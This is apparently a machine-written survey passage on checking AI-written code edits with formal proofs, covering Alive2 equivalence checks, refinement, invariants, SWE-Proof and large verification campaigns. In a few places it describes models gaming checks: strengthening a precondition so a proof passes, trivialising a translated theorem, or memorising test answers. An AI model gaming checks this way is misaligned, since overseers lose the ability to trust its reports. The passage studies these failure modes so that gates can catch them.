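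Some strong solvers still produce no certificates. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (Janota and Jakubův, 2026) describes primo, an agent-written solver for linear arithmetic that outperformed the winner of its category in the 2026 SMT competition. The paper reports no proof output. Janota and Jakubův relied on fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, but it missed some bugs until they wrote additional fuzzers by hand. A loop that edited primo would also have to rely on fuzzing until someone added certificates.

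### Answers without a cheap certificate

Some tasks are easy to check completely. Green and colleagues give the example of a lossless compressor, whose output a checker can decompress and compare with the original. Other tasks allow only a partial check. A program that plans deliveries can easily show that its schedule never puts a van in two places at once, but proving that no cheaper schedule exists may take as long as finding the schedule did. A team could then certify only that the schedule is valid, not that it is the cheapest. Similarly, the SAT Competition has an experimental track that admits solvers whose methods cannot yet produce certificates.

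An operating system is harder still to check, and Green and colleagues see no way to tell whether one written by agents is correct. It acts continually on files and devices rather than returning a single answer that a checker could withhold. Software that controls a car's brakes has a similar problem, since "unknown" is not an acceptable response when the driver presses the pedal. A team needs a proof about the code itself to know that an edit to such a program is safe on untested inputs.

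## Proving that an edit preserves the program's behaviour

When an edit isn't supposed to change what a program does, the gate can use the old version as the specification and require a proof that the new one gives the same outputs. Such a proof may matter most for optimisation, because a program can run faster by skipping part of its work. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimisation system had accepted.

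### Asking a solver for a difference

The basic method turns both versions into formulas, requires their inputs to be equal, and asks a solver for an input on which their outputs differ:

is there an x with Old(x) ≠ New(x)?

An answer is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that no such x exists, the two versions are equivalent.

Suppose x is an 8-bit signed integer, which can hold values from −128 to 127, and results outside this range wrap around. A model proposes two rewrites:

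| Old | New | Input on which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| x × 8 | x with its bits shifted three places left | None |
| −x < 0 | x > 0 | −128 |

The first edit is valid because shifting three places multiplies by eight, and both versions drop the bits that don't fit. For x = 100, both give 32, because 800 wraps around to 32. The second edit looks like ordinary algebra and is right for 255 of the 256 values. It fails for −128 because 128 is out of range, so −(−128) wraps around to −128. The old test then returns true and the new one returns false. A hundred random tests would miss this about two times in three. With 32-bit numbers, where only one value in 4.3 billion is affected, they would almost never find it.

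Alive2 applies this kind of check to LLVM, the compiler framework used by Clang and Rust. It compares code in LLVM's intermediate language before and after an optimisation, an approach called translation validation. It usually answers quickly, but it can fail on multiplication and division. For example, if x and y are unsigned numbers, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* that Alive2 could not confirm this for 32-bit numbers in two hours.

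### Undefined behaviour and refinement

Whether the rewrite from −x < 0 to x > 0 is valid depends on what overflow means. LLVM lets a compiler mark a subtraction as one that never overflows. If it overflows anyway, the result is a special value called poison, which spreads to whatever the program computes from it. Other errors, such as division by zero, are immediate undefined behaviour. Alive2 therefore checks refinement, which Liao and colleagues define case by case for each input:

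- If the old version triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the new one may do anything.
- If the old version returns poison, the new one may return any value, or poison, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the old version returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value.

If the subtraction in −x carries the no-overflow mark, the old test, −x < 0, returns poison at −128. Rewriting it as x > 0 is valid because the new test may return false where the old one returned poison. The opposite edit is invalid because it replaces an ordinary answer with poison at −128. Unlike equivalence, refinement may therefore hold in only one direction.

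### Loops, memory and side effects

Because a loop can repeat any number of times, a solver can't check every case one by one. Alive2 copies out the loop body a fixed number of times before comparing the original and edited code, so it can miss a fault that appears only on a later pass.

In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to vectorise loops, which means rewriting them to process several numbers at once. They used the verifier Alive2 to compare one pass of the new loop, covering eight numbers, with eight passes of the old one, assuming that the number of elements was a multiple of eight. One of the paper's example loops needs this assumption, because with ten elements it would process sixteen and overwrite six that it should leave alone.

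Induction can cover any number of passes. In an example from Liao and colleagues, a loop starts with n divided by a, rounded down, and counts how many times it can subtract b. The new version divides n by a × b instead. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop starts at 33, subtracts 4 eight times and returns 8, and 100 divided by 12 is also 8 after rounding down. The proof uses this invariant:

subtractions made so far + subtractions still possible = n / (a × b), rounded down

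Each pass adds one to the first number and subtracts one from the second, so their sum stays the same. When no more subtractions are possible, the count equals the quotient. The proof also requires that a × b is nonzero and does not overflow.

Memory complicates these proofs because two names may refer to the same location. Taneja and colleagues discuss a loop that sets a[i] to b[i] + 1. Suppose array b begins one position before array a, so that b[1] and a[0] are the same memory cell, and every cell starts at 0. The original loop writes 1, then reads that 1 as b[1] and writes 2, and so on up to 8. The vectorised loop reads eight zeros first and then writes eight ones. Alive2 detects this difference unless the user specifies that the arrays never overlap. A gate that relies on this assumption needs a way to ensure that callers never pass overlapping arrays.

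Side effects are harder still, since a proof needs a model of everything the program can affect. Ye and colleagues work in Lean and leave out functions that read files, print output or call code written in other languages, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do.

### What passes Alive2

A validator can catch many errors that tests miss. When GPT-4 was used to vectorise 149 loops, it produced versions of 125 that gave the right outputs on random inputs. Alive2 and some extra techniques proved 57 of these versions correct within the limits above, showed that 37 (nearly a third) were wrong, and left 31 undecided. One faulty version could trigger undefined behaviour because it always read an array that the original read only when a condition was false. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but many of the undecided cases came from Alive2's limits.

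More recent work mostly concerns peephole optimisations, which replace a few related instructions with cheaper ones. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes short sequences from code that LLVM has already optimised and prompts a model to improve them. If Alive2 refutes the proposal, the model receives the counterexample and may try once more. On 25 optimisations that LLVM was known to miss, six models together found 22, and the best one found 21. Feedback, including error messages, raised that model's average from 10.4 to 15.6 per round. The system also found 62 missed optimisations in other code. LLVM's developers had confirmed 28 of them and fixed another 13 when the paper appeared. They declined to act on three, since a correct rewrite isn't always worth adding to a compiler.

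A compiler needs rules that are more general than rewrites for particular numbers. Replacing x × 8 with a shift, for example, works for any power of two. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has models propose such generalisations and the conditions under which they hold, and uses Alive2 to reject incorrect ones. The method succeeded for 90 of 102 optimisations. Of the 81 that an earlier tool, Hydra, could also attempt, it succeeded for 74 and Hydra for 35. *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026) uses Alive2's verdicts as part of the reward when training a small model to optimise code.

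Someone still has to write each rule into the compiler, and Alive2 doesn't check that code. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, gave coding agents 19 such tasks from LLVM's history. They ran each patched compiler on up to 1,000 small programs per task and used Alive2 to compare every program before and after optimisation. Each successful check is a proof about only one small program, so it only tests the patch, as the certificates in IC3-Evolve do.

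Depending on the model, 97.0 to 98.5% of the small programs were valid, meaning correct and not estimated to be slower. But a single invalid result makes a patch unacceptable. By that standard, a single attempt succeeded on 47 to 68% of tasks, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 63 to 79%. Many failures concerned only speed, but three of the four models also produced incorrect transformations, on four, five and seven of the 19 tasks. In some of these, the transformed code returned poison where the original returned an ordinary value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no incorrect transformations, but often because it optimised too little.

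A proof of the rule itself would remove part of this uncertainty. Alive2 checks one number size at a time, so a result for 8-bit numbers doesn't prove the rule for 64-bit ones. Trivet, the system in Liao and colleagues' paper on Lean, can treat the size as a variable. A script splits the proof into cases and handles the routine ones, a language model fills in the rest, and Lean's kernel checks the whole proof. A second branch looks for counterexamples, which Lean also checks. Trivet proved or disproved 147 of 148 transformations, half of which were invalid.

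Of 30 valid transformations with fixed sizes and no loops, Trivet proved all 30 and Alive2 proved 20. The comparison favours Trivet, because Liao and colleagues chose half of the 30 from cases that Alive2 could not finish in ten seconds. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per case and Trivet took about eight minutes. A gate could reasonably try Alive2 first and use a model only after a timeout. Trivet does not currently support memory operations or floating-point arithmetic, and the only loops it supports are those with one simple structure. Even when a rule is proved, correct behaviour depends on the C++ code that implements it.

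### Faster algorithms with Lean proofs

Alive2 works best on short pieces of code. Ye and colleagues let agents replace whole algorithms if the agents also prove in Lean that the old and new functions agree on every valid input. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this approach produced faster versions of 156 of 189 benchmark functions.

One of the functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 3, 1, 2, 5, the longest is 1, 2, 5, so the answer is 3. The original tries both taking and skipping each number, which can mean 2^n possibilities for n numbers. The agent's version fills a table in about n² steps and ran more than 4,000 times faster on the benchmark. Proving the two versions equivalent was difficult because the table records positions in the list, while the original keeps track of the last number it took. The agent had to prove a lemma connecting the two for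 every remaining part of the list and every possible previous number. The median speedup across all 189 functions was much smaller, at about 12%.

An equivalence proof also makes it safe to tell the agent which inputs are common. With tests, the agent could store the answers to those inputs and fail on others. With a proof, it can write a fast function g for inputs that have some property Q and keep the old function f for the rest:

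New(x) = g(x) if Q(x) is true, and f(x) otherwise

The agent then needs to prove only that f and g agree wherever Q is true. Checking Q takes a little time on every call, so this is worthwhile only if the common case is much faster.

Ye and colleagues also tried whole applications, which agents first translated into Lean from C, C++, Go or Rust. Their 92 proved rewrites made the translated applications about 12% faster on average, but the optimised versions ran at only about 15% of the speed of the original programs. The proofs also start from the Lean translations, which the team had only tested against the original programs, so they would not catch a mistake in translation.

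### Translating a textbook from Rocq to Lean

A translation can come with a proof too. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a 2026 project, covers all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq. For each Rocq statement, a program called rocq-dove derives a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. People review rocq-dove's method once instead of reviewing each theorem.

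A model writes the Lean version, and another tool imports it back into Rocq, where the model proves that the imported version matches the original. The grader checks that the proof is valid, establishes the required theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions. The trusted base includes the importing tool and the few assumptions that the grader allows.

Theorem Labs counts two data type definitions as matching if each can be converted to the other without losing information. Applying this rule unchanged to theorems would make all true statements equivalent, because in Lean any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. A model could then translate "my compiler is correct" as "true". Theorem Labs therefore also requires the parts of a statement to correspond, so 1 = 1 is not an acceptable translation of 2 = 2.

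More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and models never succeeded when they tried to translate more than nine dependencies at once. With the earlier statements already translated and proved, models completed 1,237 statements, or 97%, without human help. Of the remaining 39, six were very difficult and held up the other 33. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people about 2.75 years. The 15 hours don't include the development of rocq-dove, and the project translated the book's definitions and theorem statements but not its proofs.

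### How well models write equivalence proofs

Wang and colleagues tested five models on 200 pairs of short, equivalent programs in two small languages designed for the study. When models could explain their answers in ordinary prose, they recognised the equivalence 90.6% of the time, but only 56.4% of their first formal proofs passed the checker. When they could revise their proofs using the checker's feedback, 79.7% passed, and the two strongest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, exceeded 97%.

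Opus correctly judged one pair of programs equivalent, but its argument was wrong. Both programs compute a row of pixels in a picture of the Mandelbrot set. The original resets x and y after finishing a pixel, and the optimised version resets them before starting the next one. Opus claimed that x and y always have the same values in both programs at the start of the loop over pixels. But in one run, when the second pixel begins, x and y are (0, 0) in the original and still (5, 0) in the optimised version. In its formal proof, Opus replaced the claim with a correct one that treats the first pixel, later pixels and the end of the row separately.

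The models failed at different steps. GPT-6 Luna misapplied a proof rule in 77 of its 200 first attempts. It also sometimes proved correct facts about two successive parts of a program, but the first fact was too weak for what the second required. GLM-5.3 more often assumed something false. Across all the models, assumed claims about loops were wrong 11.8% of the time, compared with 5.3% for other claims. Opus gave 58 malformed first responses. Feedback raised its success rate from 54.5% to 97.5%.

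These rates overstate how much the weaker models proved. In the proofs accepted from Luna and Qwen3.8-27B without feedback, the steps that the models assumed and left for a solver to check covered about 94% of the program statements. The solver used fixed-size numbers and a limited number of loop passes, so its checks have some of the same gaps as Alive2's. Asking the models to check the steps themselves would be worse. When they judged individual claims from the proofs, they accepted 27 of the 411 that the solver had refuted.

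### Old faults and intended changes

An equivalence gate preserves old faults, so it rejects repairs, as it did with the midpoint. If a programmer had written −x < 0 to test whether x is positive, the gate would also reject the correction to x > 0. It can't approve new features either, because they are supposed to change the output.

Requiring equivalence also works poorly for programs with many acceptable outputs. If IC3-Evolve had required identical outputs, it would probably have rejected most of its useful edits, since a model checker that searches in a different order often finds a different invariant. A gate could compare only the answers SAFE and UNSAFE, but proving that two different searches always reach the same answer may be nearly as hard as proving the new one correct.

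The same problem arises with compression, where an improved program may produce different, smaller files. lean-zip, a project that Kim Morrison leads, implements a widely used compression format in Lean and relies on a written property instead of equality with an old version. As Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes it, the project proves that compressing any data and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the same data, whatever the compression setting:

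for all data d and every setting s: decompress(compress(d, s)) = d

Agents repeatedly changed lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after every change. If a change broke the proof, the agents had to repair the proof before the project could accept the change. They could otherwise try any change, including ones that produced different compressed files, without anyone reading each version closely. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. Some other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

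The formula doesn't require the files to get smaller, so a program that copies its input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't guarantee that other software can open the files, since the compressor and decompressor could both implement the format incorrectly in the same way.

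## Proving that the edited program meets its specification

lean-zip's formula never mentions an older version of the program, so proving it after each edit is a specification proof. A gate that demands such proofs can accept repairs and new features, which an equivalence check has to reject. In return, someone must write the specification, and the model must keep the proof up to date as the code changes.

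### From code to proof obligations

A verifier breaks the claim that a program meets its specification into separate logical formulas, known as proof obligations. If all of them are true, the program is correct. This function withdraws money from an account:

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount <= balance:
        return balance - amount
    return balance
```

The precondition is that the balance is at least 0, and the postcondition is that the result is at least 0 too. The verifier follows each path through the code and collects the conditions that must be true on it. It then puts the expression that the path returns into the postcondition. Here there are two paths, and so two obligations:

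balance ≥ 0 and amount ≤ balance ⇒ balance − amount ≥ 0

balance ≥ 0 and amount > balance ⇒ balance ≥ 0

Both are true for all whole numbers, and a solver can confirm them in a fraction of a second. The first follows from the guard (the "if" line) alone, by subtracting the amount from both sides of amount ≤ balance. Only the second needs the precondition, because there the function refuses the withdrawal and returns the old balance.

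Suppose a model simplifies the function by dropping the guard, so that it always returns balance − amount. Now there is one path and one obligation:

balance ≥ 0 ⇒ balance − amount ≥ 0

This is false, because a balance of 50 and an amount of 80 give a result of −30. The gate rejects the edit and returns the two numbers to the model as a counterexample.

The obvious repair is to restore the guard. Another is to add amount ≤ balance to the precondition, which makes the obligation true without changing the function's code. Every caller must then prove that the amount it passes does not exceed the balance. GPT-4 solved the file-path task similarly, by requiring callers to supply safe names. Strengthening the precondition can be good design, but it changes the specification, so a gate with a frozen specification should not let the model do it alone.

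The obligations above also assume that integers have no size limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, an amount of −2,147,483,600 passes the guard. Subtracting it from 50 should give 2,147,483,650, which is three more than the largest 32-bit integer, so in Java it wraps around to −2,147,483,646. A verifier that models machine arithmetic would report this overflow. Requiring the amount to be at least 0 removes the problem, since the result then lies between 0 and the old balance.

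Tools such as Dafny and Verus normally check one function at a time. At each call, the tool proves the called function's precondition and then assumes its postcondition, without using its body. If an edit changes only the body of `withdraw`, the tool therefore needs a new proof only for `withdraw`. If the edit changes the specification, the tool must also check every caller again.

### Loops

A loop has too many paths to follow one by one. This one works through a list of requested withdrawals and adds up what it pays out:

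```
start = balance
paid = 0
for amount in requests:
    if amount <= balance:
        balance = balance - amount
        paid = paid + amount
```

At the end, the balance should be at least 0, and paid + balance should equal start. In this example the same two facts also work as the loop invariant. The verifier must show that they are true before the first pass, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends. These are the conditions that IC3's invariants meet for circuits, except that IC3 finds its own invariant and here the model usually has to write one. For a pass that pays out money, preserving the sum means proving

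paid + balance = start ⇒ (paid + amount) + (balance − amount) = start

which is simple algebra. With 100 in the account and requests for 30, 80 and 50, the loop pays 30, refuses 80 and pays 50. It ends with 80 paid and a balance of 20.

### Why edits break old proofs

Now suppose a model tidies the loop by deleting the line that updates paid and computing paid = start − balance after the loop instead. The results are the same as before, but the old proof fails. After the first withdrawal, paid is still 0 and the balance is 70, while the invariant requires them to add up to 100. Removing the sum from the invariant and keeping only balance ≥ 0 repairs the proof, because the new last line makes the sum correct.

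A different edit charges a fee of 1 for each withdrawal, which breaks the proof in two places. First, if the balance is 50 and the request is for 50, the guard allows the withdrawal and the balance becomes −1. This is a fault in the code, and changing the guard to amount + 1 ≤ balance fixes it. Second, paid + balance now falls short of start by 1 for every withdrawal. A better proof can't fix this, because the specification doesn't account for fees. Whoever owns the specification has to decide whether the new rule is paid + fees + balance = start.

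The repair cycle therefore starts with an edit and a failed obligation, and the model must work out what to change. A useful first step is to run the whole program on the counterexample. If the result violates the postcondition, either the code is wrong or the specification is out of date. If the result satisfies it, the invariant probably needs repair. Either way, the gate rejects the edit until the proof is complete.

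Some proofs break for reasons that have little to do with the program's logic. An automatic solver searches by rules of thumb, so a small change in a formula can turn a quick success into a timeout. Z3, a solver de Moura created before Lean, found thousands of defects at Microsoft, but its proofs of whole programs were so brittle that minor code edits broke them, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). Proofs written for a proof assistant are fragile in another way, because they are lists of commands that each work only in a certain situation. A new "if" in the code may add a case that shifts everything after it.

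*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs its own failed proofs in Rocq. In one example, which involves a loop over an array, the agent has to prove that the element at an arbitrary position j, where j is at most i, fits in a 32-bit integer. It is given that every element before position i fits, and that the element at i does too.

The agent first applied the loop invariant to j. Rocq required a proof that j < i, but the agent had only j ≤ i, so it went back and split the proof into two cases. The invariant settled the case j < i. For j = i, the agent tried to use the known fact about position i directly, and that failed too. The goal was to prove that the element is at most 2,147,483,647, while the known fact, once unfolded, was that it is less than 2,147,483,648. These are equivalent for whole numbers, but Rocq did not match them until the agent looked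 up the definition and called an arithmetic procedure. After each failure, the agent kept the lines that worked and replaced only the rest. An earlier agent, AutoRocq, found the same two cases but never unfolded the definition, and it used up its token budget.

ProofCoder proved 60% of 280 difficult obligations, 80 of them from Linux kernel code, at about half the cost of AutoRocq, which proved 47%. Nobody knows how many of the other 200 are provable, so 60% may understate what the agent can do. All the obligations came from programs that did not change, and the agent repaired its own draft proofs. Repairing an old proof after a code edit may be easier because much of it may still be usable. Still, a gate would have had to reject any edit that depended on one of the unproved 40%.

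### SWE-Proof: specifications for real repository issues

The withdrawal function is tiny and its specification is obvious. Ordinary change requests are much vaguer and concern large programs that nobody has specified. *SWE-Proof*, from September 2026, addresses this using the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which models fix reported problems in Python projects and hidden tests check the fixes. For each issue, *SWE-Proof* adds a formal specification, a corrected implementation and a proof that the implementation meets the specification.

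In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms. It computed the plot's bounding box from a simplified set of points, which could leave out a peak. The specification requires every original point to lie inside the box and each side of the box to touch at least one of those points. For the points (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1), the box must run from 0 to 2 horizontally and from 0 to 5 vertically. If the simplification dropped (1, 5), the top edge would be at 1 and that point would lie outside the box. The second requirement rules out boxes that are larger than necessary.

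The language model that wrote these specifications had a lot of help, because it saw the issue, the known fix, the faulty code and the tests. It also did not have to specify the whole project. When a fix calls an existing function without changing it, *SWE-Proof* replaces that function with an axiom, an unproved statement of what it does. For the histogram, the axiom is that the function supplying the points returns all of them, in order, when simplification is turned off. The pipeline runs the real function on many generated inputs to look for violations of the axiom, and checks that the axiom is strong enough for the proof to succeed.

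Each specification then has to pass a series of checks, including these:

| Check | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Verification | The corrected implementation has a valid proof |
| Discrimination | The faulty version fails to verify against the same specification |
| Mutation | Most versions with one operator changed also fail |
| Hygiene | The proof contains no gaps and uses only permitted imports |
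| Conformance | The implementation agrees with the real repository code on at least 100,000 generated inputs |
| Attack from both sides | Language models look for correct code that the specification would reject, and incorrect code that it would accept |
| Leakage | The specification does not give away the fix |

The discrimination check is simple and would be worth copying in any gate for bug fixes. If the old, faulty code satisfies the specification, the specification doesn't describe the bug.

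The proofs cover a version of each fix written in Lean or one of two other verification languages, but the code that people run is the Python in the repository. With Nagini, a verifier for Python with type annotations, the implementation is at least already in Python. With Lean and the third language, a model translates the implementation back into Python for the conformance test, and *SWE-Proof* calls this translation the weakest link in its guarantee. An accepted edit therefore has a proof about a close copy of the code and extensive tests linking the copy to the original.

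On the benchmark, about a quarter of the patches that passed ordinary tests were still wrong on some input. When Claude Opus 4.8 fixed the issues unaided, 85.0% of its patches passed all the hidden tests. If the same fraction of these patches were wrong, only about 64% of the issues would have a patch without a known fault.

Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share that passed the tests to 95.1%. Asking it to write its own specification and verify against that brought no improvement. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the others usually covered just part of the required behaviour. Audit failure rates were 92% for specifications from unresolved issues and 51% for those from resolved ones. These rates imply that fewer than half passed overall, so the 56% must come from a different group or a different audit.

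*SWE-Proof* comes close to a gate for edits, since each issue calls for one change to an existing program. But the issues are independent, so it doesn't require maintaining a proof through a hundred successive patches, as a loop like IC3-Evolve would.

### The Anthropic and Theorem library campaign

One way to avoid writing specifications is to use ones that already exist. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest verification campaign so far, which took this approach. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, working with Theorem, the formal methods company behind lf-lean, took 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library has one or more entry points, small programs that take any string of bytes and pass it to the library. If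 an entry point crashes, the library has a bug.

Such a test already contains a specification. The tester would like to know that no input causes a crash, but can try only some of them. Claude turned the tests into theorems of roughly this form:

for every input x under 64 MB: the compiled program, run on x, exits normally

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), "exits normally" rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of an array, cause many serious security holes because an attacker can sometimes use them to take control of a program.

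The proofs are about compiled RISC-V instructions, which makes them longer but removes the need to trust the compiler. The trusted base includes Rocq, the theorem statements, and a model of how the processor and the Linux operating system behave. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in all (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). This is 900 times as long as the proof of the seL4 kernel.

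When a library could crash, no proof was possible, so Claude patched the bug and resumed the proof on the repaired code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some bugs had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic. A proof attempt finds such bugs because it must cover every case, including those that random inputs almost never reach. The guarantee applies to the patched library, so users of the old version don't benefit until they install the fix.

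The cycle of failed proof, patch and new proof resembles an edit loop, but Claude edited a library only when the proof had exposed a fault. The campaign aimed to verify particular versions of these libraries and did not check the changes their developers make every week, so a later release would need its own proof.

The other limits follow from the theorem. It covers only inputs under 64 MB and the code that the 239 entry points can reach, which may not be the whole library. Most importantly, it guarantees only that the program does not fail. A library that reads a date and returns the wrong month still satisfies the theorem, unless the test contains an assertion about the date. In SPARK's terms, most of these guarantees are at about the Silver level.

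OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. This result is stronger than lean-zip's round-trip formula because it would expose a mistake shared by the compressor and decompressor, provided that the formal version of the standard is right.

Few laptops or phones use RISC-V processors. A proof about the RISC-V version of a program does not cover versions compiled for other processors, though it is good evidence about them because most faults are in the source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, which are harder to model because their instruction set is much more complicated. Like the RISC-V proof, it applies to a fixed program. It covers a Linux process running that compiled program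 from start to finish, including the standard C library, and Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, from November 2026, proves much more about a single piece of software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied it to libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages. Cryptographers had analysed the protocol before, but a mistake in the code can make a sound design insecure. The new proofs are the first to connect the security of a widely used protocol to the unmodified code that implements it.

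The properties concern an attacker, so they are harder to state than the absence of crashes. Forward secrecy means someone who steals a user's keys today can't read yesterday's messages. Post-compromise security means a conversation becomes private again after an attacker loses access. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the opening exchange, in which two users agree on their first keys.

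The system separates writing specifications from proving them, as a gate should. One agent writes the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents write the proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The proofs come to about 6.5 million lines, though the summary of the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a model of AArch64, the instruction set of most phones. People therefore need to read only about 0.4% of the total to judge what the proofs establish, but that is still a lot to read, and any mistake in those lines affects the conclusion.

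EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team verified a small program built around libsignal, which sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. The proof does not cover other parts of libsignal, and the team verified a fixed program rather than a series of edits. The system's method of accepting proofs would suit a stream of edits, since the same check could test each new proof against the same specification. But Signal's developers would have to agree to wait for a proof before each release, and the published results do not show how long that would take.

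### A whole operating system kernel

A proof about the code can cover even an operating system, where certificate checks don't help. xv6 is a small operating system for teaching. Its kernel, the 6,657-line part that controls the hardware, now has a proof in Rocq. The verification took 102 days and found 11 bugs.

The proof is harder than the kernel's size suggests. It allows for eight processors working at once, any of which may be interrupted while running the kernel. The disk can write into memory at the same time, and the power can fail at any moment. The theorem is that if the machine starts from power-off with this kernel and disk, certain conditions remain true in every order in which these events can happen. Tests can only sample these orders, so they may never expose a fault that depends on exact timing. The proof is about the compiled kernel, so the trusted base again excludes the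 compiler, but it includes the models of the processor and devices.

This work also verified a single program. Bug fixes changed the code along the way, as in the library campaign, but the goal was to prove the finished kernel correct.

### Proofs about a copy of the program

Some projects accept a weaker guarantee to avoid proofs about machine code, which are very long. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 work on CPython, the program that runs most Python code. The agent rewrites each function in Lean, line by line, tests the copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proves theorems about the copy. A second agent has to approve the result.

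One function computes how many numbers a range contains. For the range from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3, it calculates 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3, rounded down, which is 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy uses the same formula and reproduces the wraparound of C's unsigned arithmetic at 2^64. Without the wraparound, the copy would be wrong only for enormous ranges, where bugs are more likely.

By early November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The work had led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. If a copy differs from the original on an input that no test tried, the theorem may not be true of the real program. The proofs cover only CPython 3.15.2, so a gate would have to make and test a new copy whenever someone edited the C code.

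### What proofs cost, and how often a gate could ask for them

seL4 is the usual point of comparison. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C. The newer proofs are far longer in relation to the code:

| Program | Size of the code | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, written by people | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line of C |
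| cJSON, in the library campaign | 391 lines of C | About 630,000 | About 1,600 per line of C |
| A binary in the library campaign, as OpenNET describes it | 18,000 instructions | About 600,000 | About 33 per instruction |
| CPython functions copied into Lean | 4,071 functions | 613,318, including the copies | About 150 per function |

cJSON is a library that reads and writes a common data format. Its ratio is about 70 times that of seL4, although the seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification says and the cJSON proof establishes only that the program does not crash. Several things probably contribute to this. One line of C becomes several machine instructions, and the binary also contains code from outside the library. People also keep proofs short because they have to write and maintain them, and a model has less reason to. Length says little about how far to trust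 a proof, since the kernel checks every line, but it does affect how long checking takes.

The human time needed for proofs has fallen much more clearly than proof length. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof for the Monad blockchain that took four person-weeks in July 2025, and suggests that agents could now do most of that work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected cheaper proofs to change which software is worth verifying, and wrote that he would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code without one. The campaigns of October and November 2026 support his expectation, since they included proofs about the machine code of 123 libraries, which hardly anyone would have considered attempting a year earlier.

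Gating a stream of edits takes more proof work than verifying one program. IC3-Evolve tried 200 edits to a single program. If each had needed a new proof of 600,000 lines, the total would have been 120 million lines, two thirds of the total for the library campaign. Reusing old proofs would avoid much of this work, because an edit to one function leaves most of the others unchanged. Reuse helps less with compiled code, because even a short edit can make the compiler move instructions and use different registers in other parts of the program, which may break proofs about functions that nobody edited.

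A team could instead check each edit with a proof about the source code and verify the compiled program only before a release. Proofs about source code are shorter and easier to repair, but the team would have to trust the compiler between releases. lean-zip already checks edits with source-level proofs, but its code has been in Lean from the start and has one compact property to preserve. For a large existing program, the first proof is likely to take the most work, and after that the work for each edit depends mainly on how much of the proof still holds.

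## How a gate can accept an edit it should reject

In October 2025, Succinct Labs and Nethermind announced that they had verified the core of SP1 Hypercube in Lean. SP1 runs programs compiled for RISC-V processors and produces a short cryptographic proof that each program ran correctly. It represents every instruction as a set of equations called constraints. The Lean theorems were supposed to show that any step satisfying the constraints does what the official RISC-V specification requires. The announcement listed 62 instructions, but in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) found complete and correct theorems for only 51.

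| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | There is no theorem |
| SLTI | The theorem's assumptions contradict each other |
| LB, LBU | The proof has gaps |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | The proof has gaps, and the theorem describes the wrong operation |
| JALR | The theorem excludes some valid inputs, on which SP1 turned out to fail |

These problems arose in a one-off project, and none of them came from a fault in Lean. A gate that checks every edit can fail in the same ways, and its users will probably read even less of what it accepts.

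### Missing specifications

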